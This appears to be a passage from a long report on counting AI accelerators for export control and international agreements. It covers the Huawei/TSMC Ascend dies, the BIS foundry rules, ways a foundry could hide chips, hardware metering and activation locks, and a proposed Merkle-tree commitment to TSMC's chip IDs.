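The lowest published estimate comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B logic dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's stockpile at over 2.9 million, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The researcher Lennart Heim estimates about 3 million. Both estimates are compatible with the officials' figure, which is only a minimum.

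TSMC should be able to find the exact number of dies in its lot records. The later Ascend 910C pairs two dies, each about 665 mm² according to Epoch AI, so roughly 80 fit on a 300 mm wafer. At the yields of 50 to 85 per cent that Epoch assumes for advanced logic, a wafer provides 40 to 68 good dies, and the 2.9 million dies would have taken between 43,000 and 73,000 wafers. A foundry does not lose track of that many wafers, and no published account suggests that TSMC did.

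The teardown of one processor was enough to show that TSMC's dies were reaching Huawei, but not how many. Once engineers had matched the die to Sophgo's order, TSMC could look up in its factory records how many wafers of that design it had delivered.

### Dies waiting to become accelerators

Even the exact number of dies would not give the number of accelerators. An Ascend 910B has one of these logic dies and a 910C has two, and some packages fail during assembly. CSIS estimated that 2 million dies would make about 750,000 of the 910C, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Two million dies could fill a million packages, so the estimate implies that a quarter of them are lost. The same assumptions give these results for the two published die counts:

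| How Huawei uses the dies | From 2 million dies | From 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| One die per package, no losses | 2 million accelerators | 2.9 million accelerators |
| Two dies per package, no losses | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| Two dies per package, a quarter lost | 750,000 | about 1.09 million |

The date of production is uncertain too, because Huawei could store the dies and package them as memory became available. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites CSIS for the claim that Huawei had also stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory for more than a year of production. SemiAnalysis considers memory, not logic dies, the main limit on Huawei's output. Notebookcheck reports that a later teardown also found TSMC dies in Huawei's next model, the 910C, so Huawei had kept some of them for it.

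SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and projects 805,000 for 2025, about 1.3 million in total. These would have used 1.3 million dies at one per package, or 2.6 million at two. If all the dies had come from the TSMC stockpile of 2.9 million, between 0.3 and 1.6 million would have been left at the end of 2025, minus those Huawei lost in packaging. Any dies that SMIC supplied would increase the number left.

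A count of finished packages alone would miss a stock of dies big enough for hundreds of thousands more accelerators. If an inspectorate took Taiwan's 2.9 million dies and China's 1.3 million packages as two entries for "AI chips produced", it would get 4.2 million, because the dies inside the packages would be in the total twice. Listing bare dies separately avoids both errors:

*dies delivered = dies in good packages + dies lost in packaging + dies in stock*

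The last entry is hard to check by physical search. At the usual wafer thickness of about 0.78 mm, 2.9 million dies of this size contain about 1.5 cubic metres of silicon. They would take up much more space in trays and boxes but would still fit in an ordinary storeroom, and stored dies use no electricity. An inspector would be more likely to find the discrepancy by comparing records of the foundry's deliveries with records of the packager's use of dies.

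### A correct wafer count with the wrong label

That comparison works only if the inspector knows which of the foundry's deliveries to check. TSMC's MES could have logged every Sophgo lot correctly, from the first process step to shipping. The customer's name was also accurate, because Sophgo placed the orders. If TSMC did not know the dies were for Huawei, its records could not have shown that.

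TSMC can use data from its own machines to determine how many dies it made, but it also needs information from outside the factory to determine what the dies are and who they are for. If TSMC had reported its AI production in 2024 from the product descriptions in its files, the wafer total could have been exact while the AI total was two to three million dies too low. Checking that every wafer was counted would not have revealed the error, because none were missing.

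Authentic entries would not have been enough either. If the dies carried ECIDs and an inspector read one from an Ascend processor, TSMC's database would return a genuine lot and list Sophgo as the customer. That record would still be useful because it would contradict the Huawei label on the package, but the inspector would first need the processor.

An inspectorate could rely less on labels if it sorted products by features that a foundry can measure. The foundry knows the process generation and the die area, and it has the layout, where an engineer could look for the wide connections that high-bandwidth memory requires. A rule requiring an explanation for every large die on an advanced process would also cover many server processors and graphics chips, but customers would find it hard to evade by renaming a product.

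The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a design file may not clearly reveal a chip's performance, and that contracts can prohibit a foundry from analysing the file at all. The bureau's previous guidance had treated a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. The bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export controls' performance limits, and that a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another firm combine it with others. It therefore wanted a test based on the process generation, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry and packager can work out together.

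### The presumption

The foundry rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It applies to logic chips made at the 16/14 nm generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. A foundry or outside packager exporting such a chip must presume that it is meant for a data centre and belongs to category 3A090.a, the US control category for the most powerful AI chips. Unless the company can overcome that presumption, it needs a licence wherever the category requires one. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the rule's purpose as closing a gap caused by foundries' trouble classifying the chips they made.

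The category itself depends on computing speed, which BIS measures as total processing performance:

*total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length*

A chip falls into the category if its score is 4,800 or more. For example, a chip that performs 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that scores at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance is high enough relative to its die area. These speeds aren't visible on a wafer, so the foundry would normally get them from the designer.

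BIS accepts a designer's figures only if it has some reason to trust the company. The rule lists 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. A datasheet from one of them overcomes the presumption if it puts the chip below the limits. BIS also created a temporary class of authorised designers. These companies must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate on export controls, and neither they nor their ultimate parent can be based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An authorised designer must give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to BIS.

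### The packager's statement

A chip from any other designer could originally pass if the company that packaged it attested that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That company had to be either the foundry itself, packaging the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packagers, among them ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no higher figure for 2028.

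To estimate the number of transistors in a package, the company multiplies the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds the results. This usually overstates the true number, so if the estimate is below 30 billion, the true number should be too. For borderline cases, the company may run standard design software on the layout file instead.

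The 665 mm² Ascend die would exceed the limit on any process that fits more than about 45 million transistors into a square millimetre. A commonly quoted figure for TSMC's 7 nm process is about 90 million, which would give:

*665 × 90 million ≈ 60 billion transistors*

A 200 mm² die on the same process would have about 18 billion transistors and could pass, but a package containing two of them would have 36 billion and could not. The foundry makes the same die in both cases, so only the packager knows which product the die goes into.

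The rule thus gives a packager's record legal effect. If the packager's statement is true, the foundry can treat the chip as uncontrolled. BIS can suspend or revoke the status of a packager it no longer trusts, so a packager with many customers risks a lot by making a false statement. However, the foundry may have to export the die before the packager has assembled anything, and then the statement describes a planned package.

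Production counts could test such a statement afterwards. If a packager received 1,000 of the 200 mm² dies and put one in each package, it should have shipped nearly 1,000 packages. If it shipped 480, it probably put two in each or sent about half the dies elsewhere. The foundry rule does not require these figures, and a packager can truthfully state a product's transistor count without saying how many it made.

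### What reaches the government

Foundries must report some quantities to BIS every quarter. The requirement covers foundries that make chips in the controlled category for authorised designers, or chips that they must presume to be in that category. They report each designer's name and contact details, the product names, any known model numbers and the number of chips sold. They also send a form with questions about the customer, such as whether it lacks a website, shares senior staff with a blacklisted company, or has placed an order too large for a company of its size. The foundry must investigate any "yes" answer before it proceeds.

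| Evidence | Who supplies it | Basis in production records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process generation | Foundry | The lot's process history | The foundry, with BIS able to investigate |
| Computing performance | Approved or authorised designer | None, since it comes from the design | BIS vets approved designers; foundries screen authorised ones |
| Transistor count | Foundry or approved packager | Die area, process and number of dies per package | BIS vets the packager |
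| Presence of high-bandwidth memory | Foundry or approved packager | Parts used in the package | BIS vets the packager |
| Customer form | Foundry | None, since it comes from background checks | BIS receives the answers |
| Quantity sold | Foundry | Shipping and sales records | BIS receives the total |

The last row shows the most serious omission for a chip balance. The reports cover sales to authorised designers but not to approved ones, which design nearly all the leading accelerators made outside China. BIS may therefore receive the exact quantity for a small start-up in Taiwan and none for Nvidia. This makes sense for export control, because the bureau is looking for unknown companies that might be fronts. An inspectorate that needed a production total would have to extend the reports to every designer.

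BIS also vets companies more than it checks the quantities they report. A committee of government agencies reviews each application for the approved lists, and applicants must keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS chose the first 24 packagers itself, using public and government information, and nothing in the rule indicates that they agreed to the same conditions. TSMC was among them even though Commerce was already investigating its work for Sophgo. The rule does not require anyone to compare the quantities a foundry reports with its wafer starts or with deliveries of memory.

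### The rule in December 2026

The foundry rule is still in force, but BIS amended it in April 2026. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end of the temporary arrangement for authorised designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies for approved status by then can remain authorised for another 180 days, until about the end of June 2027.

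A larger change came into force on 19 November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which keeps the presumption but limits the use of transistor statements. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, a statement from the foundry or the packager no longer counts if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a country group of concern, which includes China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The only remaining way to overcome the presumption is through an approved or authorised designer.

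Under the original text, a company like Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, but it could have ordered a smaller die and asked a packager for a statement. The amendment closes that option. According to 이, it targets Chinese investors who set up companies in Southeast Asia and split a design into parts that stay below the transistor limit. A packager could report truthfully on each part and still not detect the plan if someone else joined the parts later.

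The November rule also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate January 2025 regulation that would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation. Exporters now need licences for particular destinations, companies and uses, so the presumption has less effect on a shipment between two countries outside those controls. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so further changes are possible.

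### Objections and replies

The main commercial objection is that the November change will hurt smaller chip designers and the firms that serve them. Designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor statements, according to 이, and six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean. ETNews therefore expects Samsung's foundry and the country's packagers to suffer. An honest designer in Singapore with a modest chip must now get approved, or its foundry may need a licence, even if an approved packager would vouch for the transistor count. Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that parts of the November rule were unexpected and will greatly affect many industries.

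BIS answers that the risk of diversion in these countries is too high to leave the decision to private companies, and that the change gives the government oversight of designers who use foundries abroad. The Sophgo case supports the first point, since TSMC made the dies even though it risked a billion-dollar penalty. The case gives less support for removing packagers' statements. A truthful statement would have shown that the Ascend die had far more than 30 billion transistors, so the original rule would probably have stopped that order.

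The Semiconductor Industry Association sent BIS comments and questions about individual provisions of the foundry rule in March 2025 (SIA, 2025). BIS had argued in the rule that the burden would be minimal, because only a few foundries can make chips in the controlled category and they are well placed to collect the information. It expected 375 more licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total. That is under 15 minutes per submission, which seems low for paperwork that can include investigating a customer's owners and senior engineers. When BIS extended the deadline in April 2026, it said that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications.

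## False yields, unrecorded wafers and activation locks

TSMC's records probably had the right number of Sophgo dies but described them incorrectly. A foundry could also record the wrong number, by mistake or on purpose. Yield is an obvious figure to falsify, because outsiders rarely see how many dies fail, and factories do sometimes lose thousands of wafers at once.

### An alleged falsification and a real loss

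In February 2022 South Korean media reported that Samsung was auditing its foundry business, which makes chips for Samsung's own phones and for customers such as Qualcomm. *Fraud at Samsung's chip division under investigation after huge order loss* (Farooqui, 2022) cites a report alleging that executives might have fabricated yield figures for the 5 nm and 4 nm processes. Samsung reportedly also wanted to know where the money set aside for improving those yields had gone. Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* traces the story to the outlet InfoStock Daily, which quoted an unnamed Samsung official as saying that the foundry was struggling to deliver its orders, which raised doubts about the yields it was thought to have achieved.

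The established press confirmed the audit but not the alleged fraud. *Yield troubles at Samsung Electronics endanger big bets*, by Park Eun-jee of the South Korean newspaper group JoongAng, describes the audit but does not mention falsified data. Nenni reposted the article on an industry forum. The audit was the first of its kind since the foundry became a separate division in 2017, and Samsung called it "a regular event to enhance competitiveness". Park wrote that Korean media put the 4 nm yield at 20 to 30 per cent, which Samsung would not confirm.

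That April, Samsung told investors that worries about its yields were excessive. *Samsung Electronics "Foundry Yield Stabilization... Confident in Memory Superiority"* (Park and Kim, 2022) reports that the company called its 5 nm process mature and said its 4 nm process was improving as expected after a slow start. Samsung seems never to have published the audit's findings, so the allegation remains unproven. In an August 2024 memo, the new head of its chip business, Jun Young-hyun, told staff to stop "hiding or avoiding problems" (Lee, 2024, *Samsung chips boss warns that firm risks getting caught in ‘vicious cycle’*). The memo was about the division's culture in general and is not evidence that anyone falsified yields.

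If the allegation was true, managers overstated yields to look successful. A government that wanted to hide accelerators would need the reported yields to be too low. But the comparison of claimed yields with deliveries that reportedly raised the doubts could point to either overstated yields or diverted chips. For example, a foundry that starts 100 wafers with 500 dies each and claims a yield of 80 per cent should deliver 40,000 chips. If it delivers 17,500, either the yield was 35 per cent or 22,500 good chips went somewhere else.

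The case also qualifies the argument that factories keep honest records because their engineers need them. Engineers may have correct data while their managers report something else, so an inspector should ask for the testers' own results rather than a summary.

TSMC really did lose wafers in 2019. On 19 January it discovered that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuit patterns, had contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B. According to TSMC (2019), an abnormally treated component had created a foreign polymer in the photoresist. The company noticed the damage to its 12 nm and 16 nm wafers only later, when their yields fell below normal. It then scrapped more wafers than it had first planned. It expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter and recover it in the next by making replacements.

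TSMC never published the number of wafers affected by the contamination. It first estimated 10,000 and hoped to salvage some of them in part, according to bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue*. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* mentions media reports of between 10,000 and 30,000, but TSMC confirmed neither figure.

The public figures are hard to reconcile. If TSMC lost $550 million of revenue on 30,000 wafers, each was worth about $18,000, and if it lost only 10,000, each was worth $55,000. Even $18,000 looks too high for a 16 nm wafer, which is much older and cheaper than the 3 nm wafer for which Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 in 2025. Either TSMC scrapped more than 30,000 wafers, or the $550 million also included wafers that were only delayed. TSMC's 2019 annual report records a loss of NT$3.4 billion (roughly $110 million) from the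 contamination but does not convert it into a number of wafers.

Under a chip balance, an inspector would need a way to confirm a loss like this. At the yields in the invented lot from earlier, 30,000 wafers would hold about 1.26 million good dies, so a government could hide more than a million accelerators by falsely reporting one such accident. A real accident leaves evidence outside the production log. TSMC's customers knew their deliveries were late because the company rescheduled them one by one. The supplier knew which batch of photoresist it had delivered, and the scrapped wafers remained as evidence until someone destroyed them.

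An inspector would also hear false reports of accidents. In 2024 a media report claimed that Samsung's foundry had lost a large number of wafers to a severe defect. Fan and Lin write in *Samsung denies rumored D accident in foundry processing that caused wafer losses* that Samsung called the report groundless.

### False entries and what should contradict them

A company could keep chips out of a production total by recording good dies as failures, by leaving whole wafers out of its system, or by classifying ordinary production as engineering samples. (Altering a correct record afterwards is a separate problem.) Each method leaves a different discrepancy:

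| False entry | What the production log shows | Evidence that should contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies entered as failures | The right number of wafers, with a low yield | Memory stacks and substrates used; the failed dies themselves |
| Wafers never entered | Nothing | Machine logs, mask use, blank wafers bought, memory stacks |
| Production entered as engineering samples | The right number of wafers and dies, in the wrong category | Memory stacks, final test results, payments, where the samples went |

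To leave a lot out of the system, someone has to keep it out of the log of every machine that processes it. A lot of 25 wafers, at 500 steps each, would normally produce 12,500 records, one per wafer per step. Staff could run the machines by hand with logging switched off, but this would leave long gaps in the logs. An inspector could compare those gaps with electricity use or with the maintenance schedule, since parts wear out whether or not the work is logged.

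Gaps in machine logs can also have innocent causes. On 3 August 2018 a computer virus affected some of TSMC's computer systems and factory machines, and the company took until 6 August to recover all the machines. An inspector who treated every gap as a sign of cheating would have raised a false alarm.

A log of exposures for each mask gives a count for one chip model, while most other traces inside the fab mix many products together. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one design, and a lithography machine prints that layer by shining light through it. If each exposure prints one die, a lot of 25 wafers with 60 positions each needs 1,500 exposures for each layer printed this way. But a foundry that makes its own masks could make a second set and keep it out of the log.

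Material purchases are weaker evidence. Every product in the fab uses photoresist and gases, and a few unrecorded lots would hardly change the total. Blank wafers are a better guide because one blank can become at most one finished wafer. But fabs also use blanks to check their machines, and a company could overstate how many it used for that.

Payment records could expose a foundry that secretly sells extra copies of a customer's design, since somebody pays for those copies. The records are less useful against a government, which could pay through a construction subsidy or an unrelated contract, and a state-owned fab might not need a payment at all.

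Engineering samples are harder to judge because the log is complete and some samples are genuine. Genuine samples usually come in small numbers, though, and many end up damaged or in a laboratory. If a thousand "samples" all have a full set of memory and pass final test, they are working accelerators. The simplest remedy is to count every working package as production, whatever the factory calls it, and to subtract a sample only when an inspector has seen it destroyed.

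### Sixty good dies reported as failures

The invented lot had 1,380 dies at wafer test, of which 966 passed, and the packager turned those into 900 accelerators. Suppose that the foundry records 60 of the good dies as failures and sends them secretly to the packager, which joins in the deception. If the hidden dies survive packaging at the same rate as the others, the figures are:

| | Actual | Reported |
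|---|---|---|
| Dies tested | 1,380 | 1,380 |
| Dies that passed | 966 | 906 |
| Yield at wafer test | 70.0% | 65.7% |
| Memory stacks used | 4,830 | 4,530 |
| Accelerators shipped | 900 | 844 |

The packager has hidden 56 accelerators. In 1,000 such lots it would hide 56,000, about 6 per cent of production.

The lower yield might well pass as ordinary variation, because defects tend to cluster. A bad batch of chemicals or a badly adjusted machine affects many dies at once, so the number of good dies varies more from lot to lot than it would if each die failed independently. If failures were independent, that number would typically vary by about 17, and a difference of 60 would look odd.

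Over 1,000 lots the random variation would average out, but the inspector would still need to know what the average should be. A company that understated its yield from the first day would consistently record 66 per cent. The inspector could compare that with yields from before the agreement or with another chip on the same process. Neither comparison is exact, because yields usually rise as a process matures and are lower for larger dies.

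The extra memory is harder to explain. Packaging the 60 hidden dies takes 60 × 5 = 300 memory stacks that the reported production does not need, or 300,000 over 1,000 lots. The packager could claim that its machines spoiled them. An inspector could then ask to see the spoiled stacks and read the serial numbers of those that still worked. Each hidden package also needs a substrate, but substrates are cheaper and easier to overorder, so a surplus of 60 would be less suspicious.

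The failed dies provide another check if the agreement requires the foundry to keep them. The log would list 474 failures, but only 414 bad dies would exist. If an inspector chose 20 of the 474 at random and asked to see them, the chance of missing all 60 absent dies would be about 6 per cent:

*(414/474) × (413/473) × … × (395/455) ≈ 0.06*

The foundry could fill the empty places with bad dies from another lot. If the dies had ECIDs, the ECIDs would show the wrong lot, unless the foundry had left their fuses blank.

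### If the memory maker helps

The comparison fails if the memory maker reports 4,530 stacks delivered instead of 4,830. It then has to hide the other 300 in its own records by the same methods, for example by recording 300 good stacks as failures. Those stacks contain thousands of memory dies, which came from wafers with their own test results, machine logs and purchase records. An inspector could look for the discrepancy in those records.

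It would be harder to find, though, because a memory maker supplies many customers and the missing stacks are a small share of its output. A company making ten million stacks a year could hide 300,000 by overstating its failure rate by three percentage points. The inspector would have to examine the whole memory business to find a discrepancy that was obvious in the packager's accounts.

The likelihood of such help depends on who owns the companies and where they are. TSMC depends on South Korean and American memory makers, so a joint deception would usually involve more than one government. Samsung makes logic chips and memory and also packages them, so it could in principle make an entire accelerator without another company knowing how many parts went into it. A country with its own foundries and memory makers could also order both to lie. The best remaining evidence would then come from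 any foreign suppliers of machines, blank wafers and chemicals.

As the deception spread from one company to the next, more people would have to keep the secret, making it more likely that an employee would tell someone. No accounting test depends on this.

### Counting chips by their identities

All these checks look for the effects of a hidden chip after a factory has made it. Engineers have also tried to give someone outside the factory their own count of the chips it makes, using a method called hardware metering. It was originally meant to protect chip designers from foundries that made and sold extra copies.

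*Hardware Metering* (Koushanfar and Qu, 2001) proposed the first scheme of this kind. It describes a designer that orders 10 million chips from a foundry, then learns from a market survey that about 12 million similar products are in use. The designer suspects the foundry but cannot prove anything because every copy is identical.

Their solution was to make a small part of the control circuit programmable after fabrication. Each chip gets a slightly different internal arrangement but does the same job, so the arrangement serves as its identity. Two chips with the same identity, or one with an identity the foundry never reported, would prove misconduct. If a foundry reports *p* chips and secretly makes *n* more with new identities, a chip picked at random is unreported with probability:

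*n / (n + p)*

In the invented lot this is 56/900, or about 6 per cent. Someone who checked 50 accelerators from a large, well-mixed batch with that share of unreported chips would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

A foundry could instead copy identities it had already reported. Koushanfar and Qu calculated the odds of detecting this for 1,000 original chips with one copy of each. The designer would have a 47 per cent chance of finding a matching pair after checking 50 chips and a 93 per cent chance after checking 100. The sample needed grows with the square root of the number of chips, so for a million originals the designer would need to check about 3,200 for the same 93 per cent chance.

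These calculations assume that the extra chips reach the market, where the designer can buy them. This is reasonable for a foundry that cheats for profit, but a government would keep its hidden accelerators in an undeclared building, where no outsider could sample them.

In the university lecture *Hardware Metering*, Tehranipoor (2018) calls such methods passive because they identify chips but do not control them. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) lists passive metering as effective against dishonest test houses and users but not a dishonest foundry. Nvidia's device certificates have a similar limit, since a GPU without one may still work.

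### EPIC: a key for every chip

Active metering is meant to make an unreported chip useless. In 2008 Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published a design called EPIC, short for Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits. The designer adds XOR gates to the circuit. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its second input is 0 and flips it if that input is 1. A secret key supplies the second inputs. With the wrong key, some signals flip and the chip gives wrong results.

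In the activation scheme Tehranipoor describes, a chip generates its own private and public keys when the factory first switches it on, and burns them into fuses. The foundry sends the public key to the designer. The designer encrypts the secret key that unlocks the circuit so that only that chip can decrypt it, and sends it back. Because the foundry cannot use one activation message for two chips, the number of messages the designer has sent is an upper limit on the number of working chips.

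The limit is too high to use as a production total. According to *CSST* (Rahman, Forte and colleagues, 2014), the foundry has to unlock chips of this type before it can test them. In the invented lot, it would need 1,380 activation messages for the dies at wafer test. It could then report 906 good dies instead of 966, hiding 60 that were already unlocked, and the designer would have no way to object.

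### Split tests: no key without a pass

The next design took the decision about good and bad chips away from the foundry. Secure Split-Test, which Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, introduced, requires the designer to check the test results before issuing a key. In this first version, the foundry and the packager had to exchange messages with the designer for each die and wait for the replies, which would have slowed production badly. Rahman and colleagues reduced the waiting in a version that works like this:

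1. Each new die generates a random number and stores it permanently. It uses the number to lock its circuit and to scramble its test results, and gives the foundry only an encrypted copy.
2. The foundry tests the locked dies. It sends the designer each die's ECID, encrypted number and scrambled result.
3. The designer decrypts the numbers, calculates what a good die would have returned in each case, and tells the foundry which dies passed.
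4. The foundry sends the wafers to the packager. The designer sends the packager a new random number, which changes the scrambling so that the packager cannot submit old results.
5. The packager tests the finished packages, which are still locked, and sends the results to the designer.
6. The designer sends back one key for each package that passed, and the packager stores the key in the chip.

Two parts of the random number, *A* and *B*, determine the key:

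*key = A XOR B*

If *A* is 1011 and *B* is 0110, the key is 1101, because XOR gives a 1 wherever the two numbers differ. Real keys are much longer. Only the designer can decrypt the random number, so only the designer can calculate the key, and each package needs its own key.

A foundry can no longer hide good dies behind a false yield. If it sends false results for 60 good dies, they fail the designer's check, never receive a key and remain useless. If it sends the true results, the designer counts the dies. For the same lot, the schemes compare as follows:

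| Scheme | Who decides that a chip is good | Keys issued | Can the foundry hide 60 good dies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koushanfar and Qu, 2001 | Foundry | None | Yes, unless someone finds one |
| EPIC, 2008 | Foundry | 1,380 | Yes, they are already unlocked |
| Secure Split-Test, 2013 | Designer | 900 | Not in working order |

The 900 keys match the number of packages that passed final test, which is the number needed for a chip balance. A package with two logic dies might need two keys. The count is also reliable only if the foundry built the lock into every die.

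### Broken guarantees and newer designs

Later research found ways to extract the key from early locks, which their designers had expected to be secure even against someone with the circuit plans and a working chip. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) reviews these attacks. Engineers then built locks to resist them, but some of these revealed the key to anyone who analysed the circuit, even without a working chip. In others, a wrong key did not reliably make the chip useless, because a nearly correct key gave the right answer almost every time.

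This matters more for an inspectorate than for most designers, because a foundry has the complete layout and a government could easily get a working chip. If the government could recover the unlocking secrets, it could activate chips without asking the key holder, whose count would then be too low with no sign of an error.

*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) used existing attacks to break recent locks with little computation. It concludes that any method without a provably secure component, such as an established cipher, has been or will be broken. Its own design, SOHNI, combines a lock with a cipher and resisted the main known attacks, but these were limited to three days on one server with 32 processors. A government could run them for months on thousands of processors.

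Newer designs also change how activation works. *COMA* (2019) criticises older schemes because each chip's key stays the same for life. In its design, the untrusted chip does not store the key, and each activation key works only once. *ICtoken* (2024) combines activation with a shared ledger that records each chip's owner and stage of production. A chip that the designer had not activated would not work, even if someone entered it in the ledger under another brand. A foundry could still make a version of the chip without the lock, but it would need altered masks.

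### Who holds the keys

Hardware metering assumes an honest designer and a possibly dishonest foundry. In a chip balance, however, the designer may be hiding chips, perhaps on its government's orders. If Nvidia or Huawei held the keys to its own accelerators, it could activate 900 and report 844, even if the lock worked perfectly.

An international inspectorate could hold the keys instead. This would give it its own count, but it could also stop a country's production by refusing to issue keys. If a country made 500,000 accelerators a year, a one-week delay would leave more than 9,000 unusable. A computer failure at the inspectorate would have the same effect as a political decision to withhold keys. A thief who copied the keys could also activate chips that nobody would count.

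Sharing control would reduce these risks. The chip could require one key from the designer and another from the inspectorate, so that neither could activate it alone. The designer would check the test results and ask the inspectorate for a key only when a package passed. The inspectorate would learn that 900 packages had passed, but not that 966 of 1,380 dies had, so the foundry's yield would stay private. Rival governments could hold the two keys and each keep its own count, though either could delay the other's chips. An agreement might require each side to issue keys within a fixed time unless it made a formal complaint.

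A shared key would not help if the designer had built a secret way around the lock into the circuit, and a cooperative foundry would make the chip as designed. To rule this out, inspectors would need to study the design files, which are among the designer's most valuable secrets, and then take apart randomly chosen chips to confirm that they matched. They could do this for accelerators from declared factories, but they would miss a separate version without a lock if it existed only at a hidden site.

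## The proposal that TSMC commit to its record of chip IDs

The blogger Naci Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of chip IDs. This is a short value that doesn't reveal the list but would no longer match it if someone changed the list afterwards. Activation locks would do nothing about the millions of accelerators already in use, because designers would have to build the locks into new chips. TSMC could protect its records of those existing chips much sooner.

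Cankaya's post cites a smuggling case from December 2025, so it was written that month or later. Cankaya now works on verifying AI agreements at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The proposal seems to have drawn little public comment, and none from TSMC.

### Smuggling, hidden data centres and insiders

One purpose of the commitment is to protect evidence that could be used against smugglers. In the December case, US authorities broke up a network that had used shell companies and false shipping papers to send, or try to send, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s to China. Investigators who seize a smuggled chip could use TSMC's record to find which lot it came from and where TSMC sent it. But an employee working with the smugglers could alter or delete the chip's entry.

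Cankaya argues from a suspected theft at TSMC that insiders could perhaps also tamper with production records. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of the company's 2 nm process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC screens. Cankaya also argues that access controls, audit logs and backups would not stop a determined insider with a state's support.

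The case is only partial evidence for that, because photographing a screen requires permission to read a record, not to change it. To erase a chip from the records convincingly, an insider would also have to change the wafer map, the packaging genealogy, the shipping log and the backups, and other companies hold some of these.

To help detect smuggling, the commitment should cover each chip's model, test result, date and recipient as well as its ID. A smuggler's accomplice would probably change the recipient and leave the ID unchanged, and a commitment to the IDs alone would not reveal the edit. Even this fuller record would end when the chip leaves TSMC. Smugglers usually get accelerators later, so the records of server makers and distributors would often be more useful to investigators.

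The other purpose is to help find secret data centres. Under an international AI agreement, inspectors can't tell how many chips they have missed unless they know how many exist. Cankaya expects that the United States and China would each distrust a list from a company under the other's control, and sees TSMC's record as a way to avoid this problem. China may not regard a Taiwanese company as neutral, though, and chips from Chinese foundries would need a separate commitment.

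For both purposes, Cankaya wants TSMC to publish its commitment before any specific dispute arises. Once governments disagree about how many chips exist, either side can allege that someone pressured TSMC into altering its record. A commitment published years earlier would be good evidence against that allegation.

### From 900 IDs to one hash

The commitment relies on a hash function such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to recover an input from its hash except by guessing.

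TSMC could put its whole list in one file and publish the file's hash, but an inspector would then need the whole file to check a single chip. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. For the 900 accelerators from the invented lot, it works like this:

1. TSMC hashes each of the 900 entries separately. These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
2. It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 450 hashes.
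3. It repeats the pairing, which leaves 225 hashes, then 113, 57, 29, 15, 8, 4 and 2. When the number is odd, the last hash moves up unchanged.
4. It hashes the final two together. The result is the root, and TSMC publishes it.

The tree is ten levels deep, because ten doublings give room for 1,024 entries and nine give room for only 512.

Suppose an inspector finds one of these accelerators in a data centre and reads its ID. TSMC supplies the chip's entry and ten hashes, one from each level, which total 320 bytes. The inspector hashes the entry, joins the result to the first of the ten hashes and hashes the pair, then repeats this with each remaining hash. If the tenth result equals the published root, the entry was in TSMC's record when the company published the root. (The last four chips on the list need only five hashes, because their branch moves up several levels without a partner.)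 The proof grows slowly with the list, and for 20 million chips it would take 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

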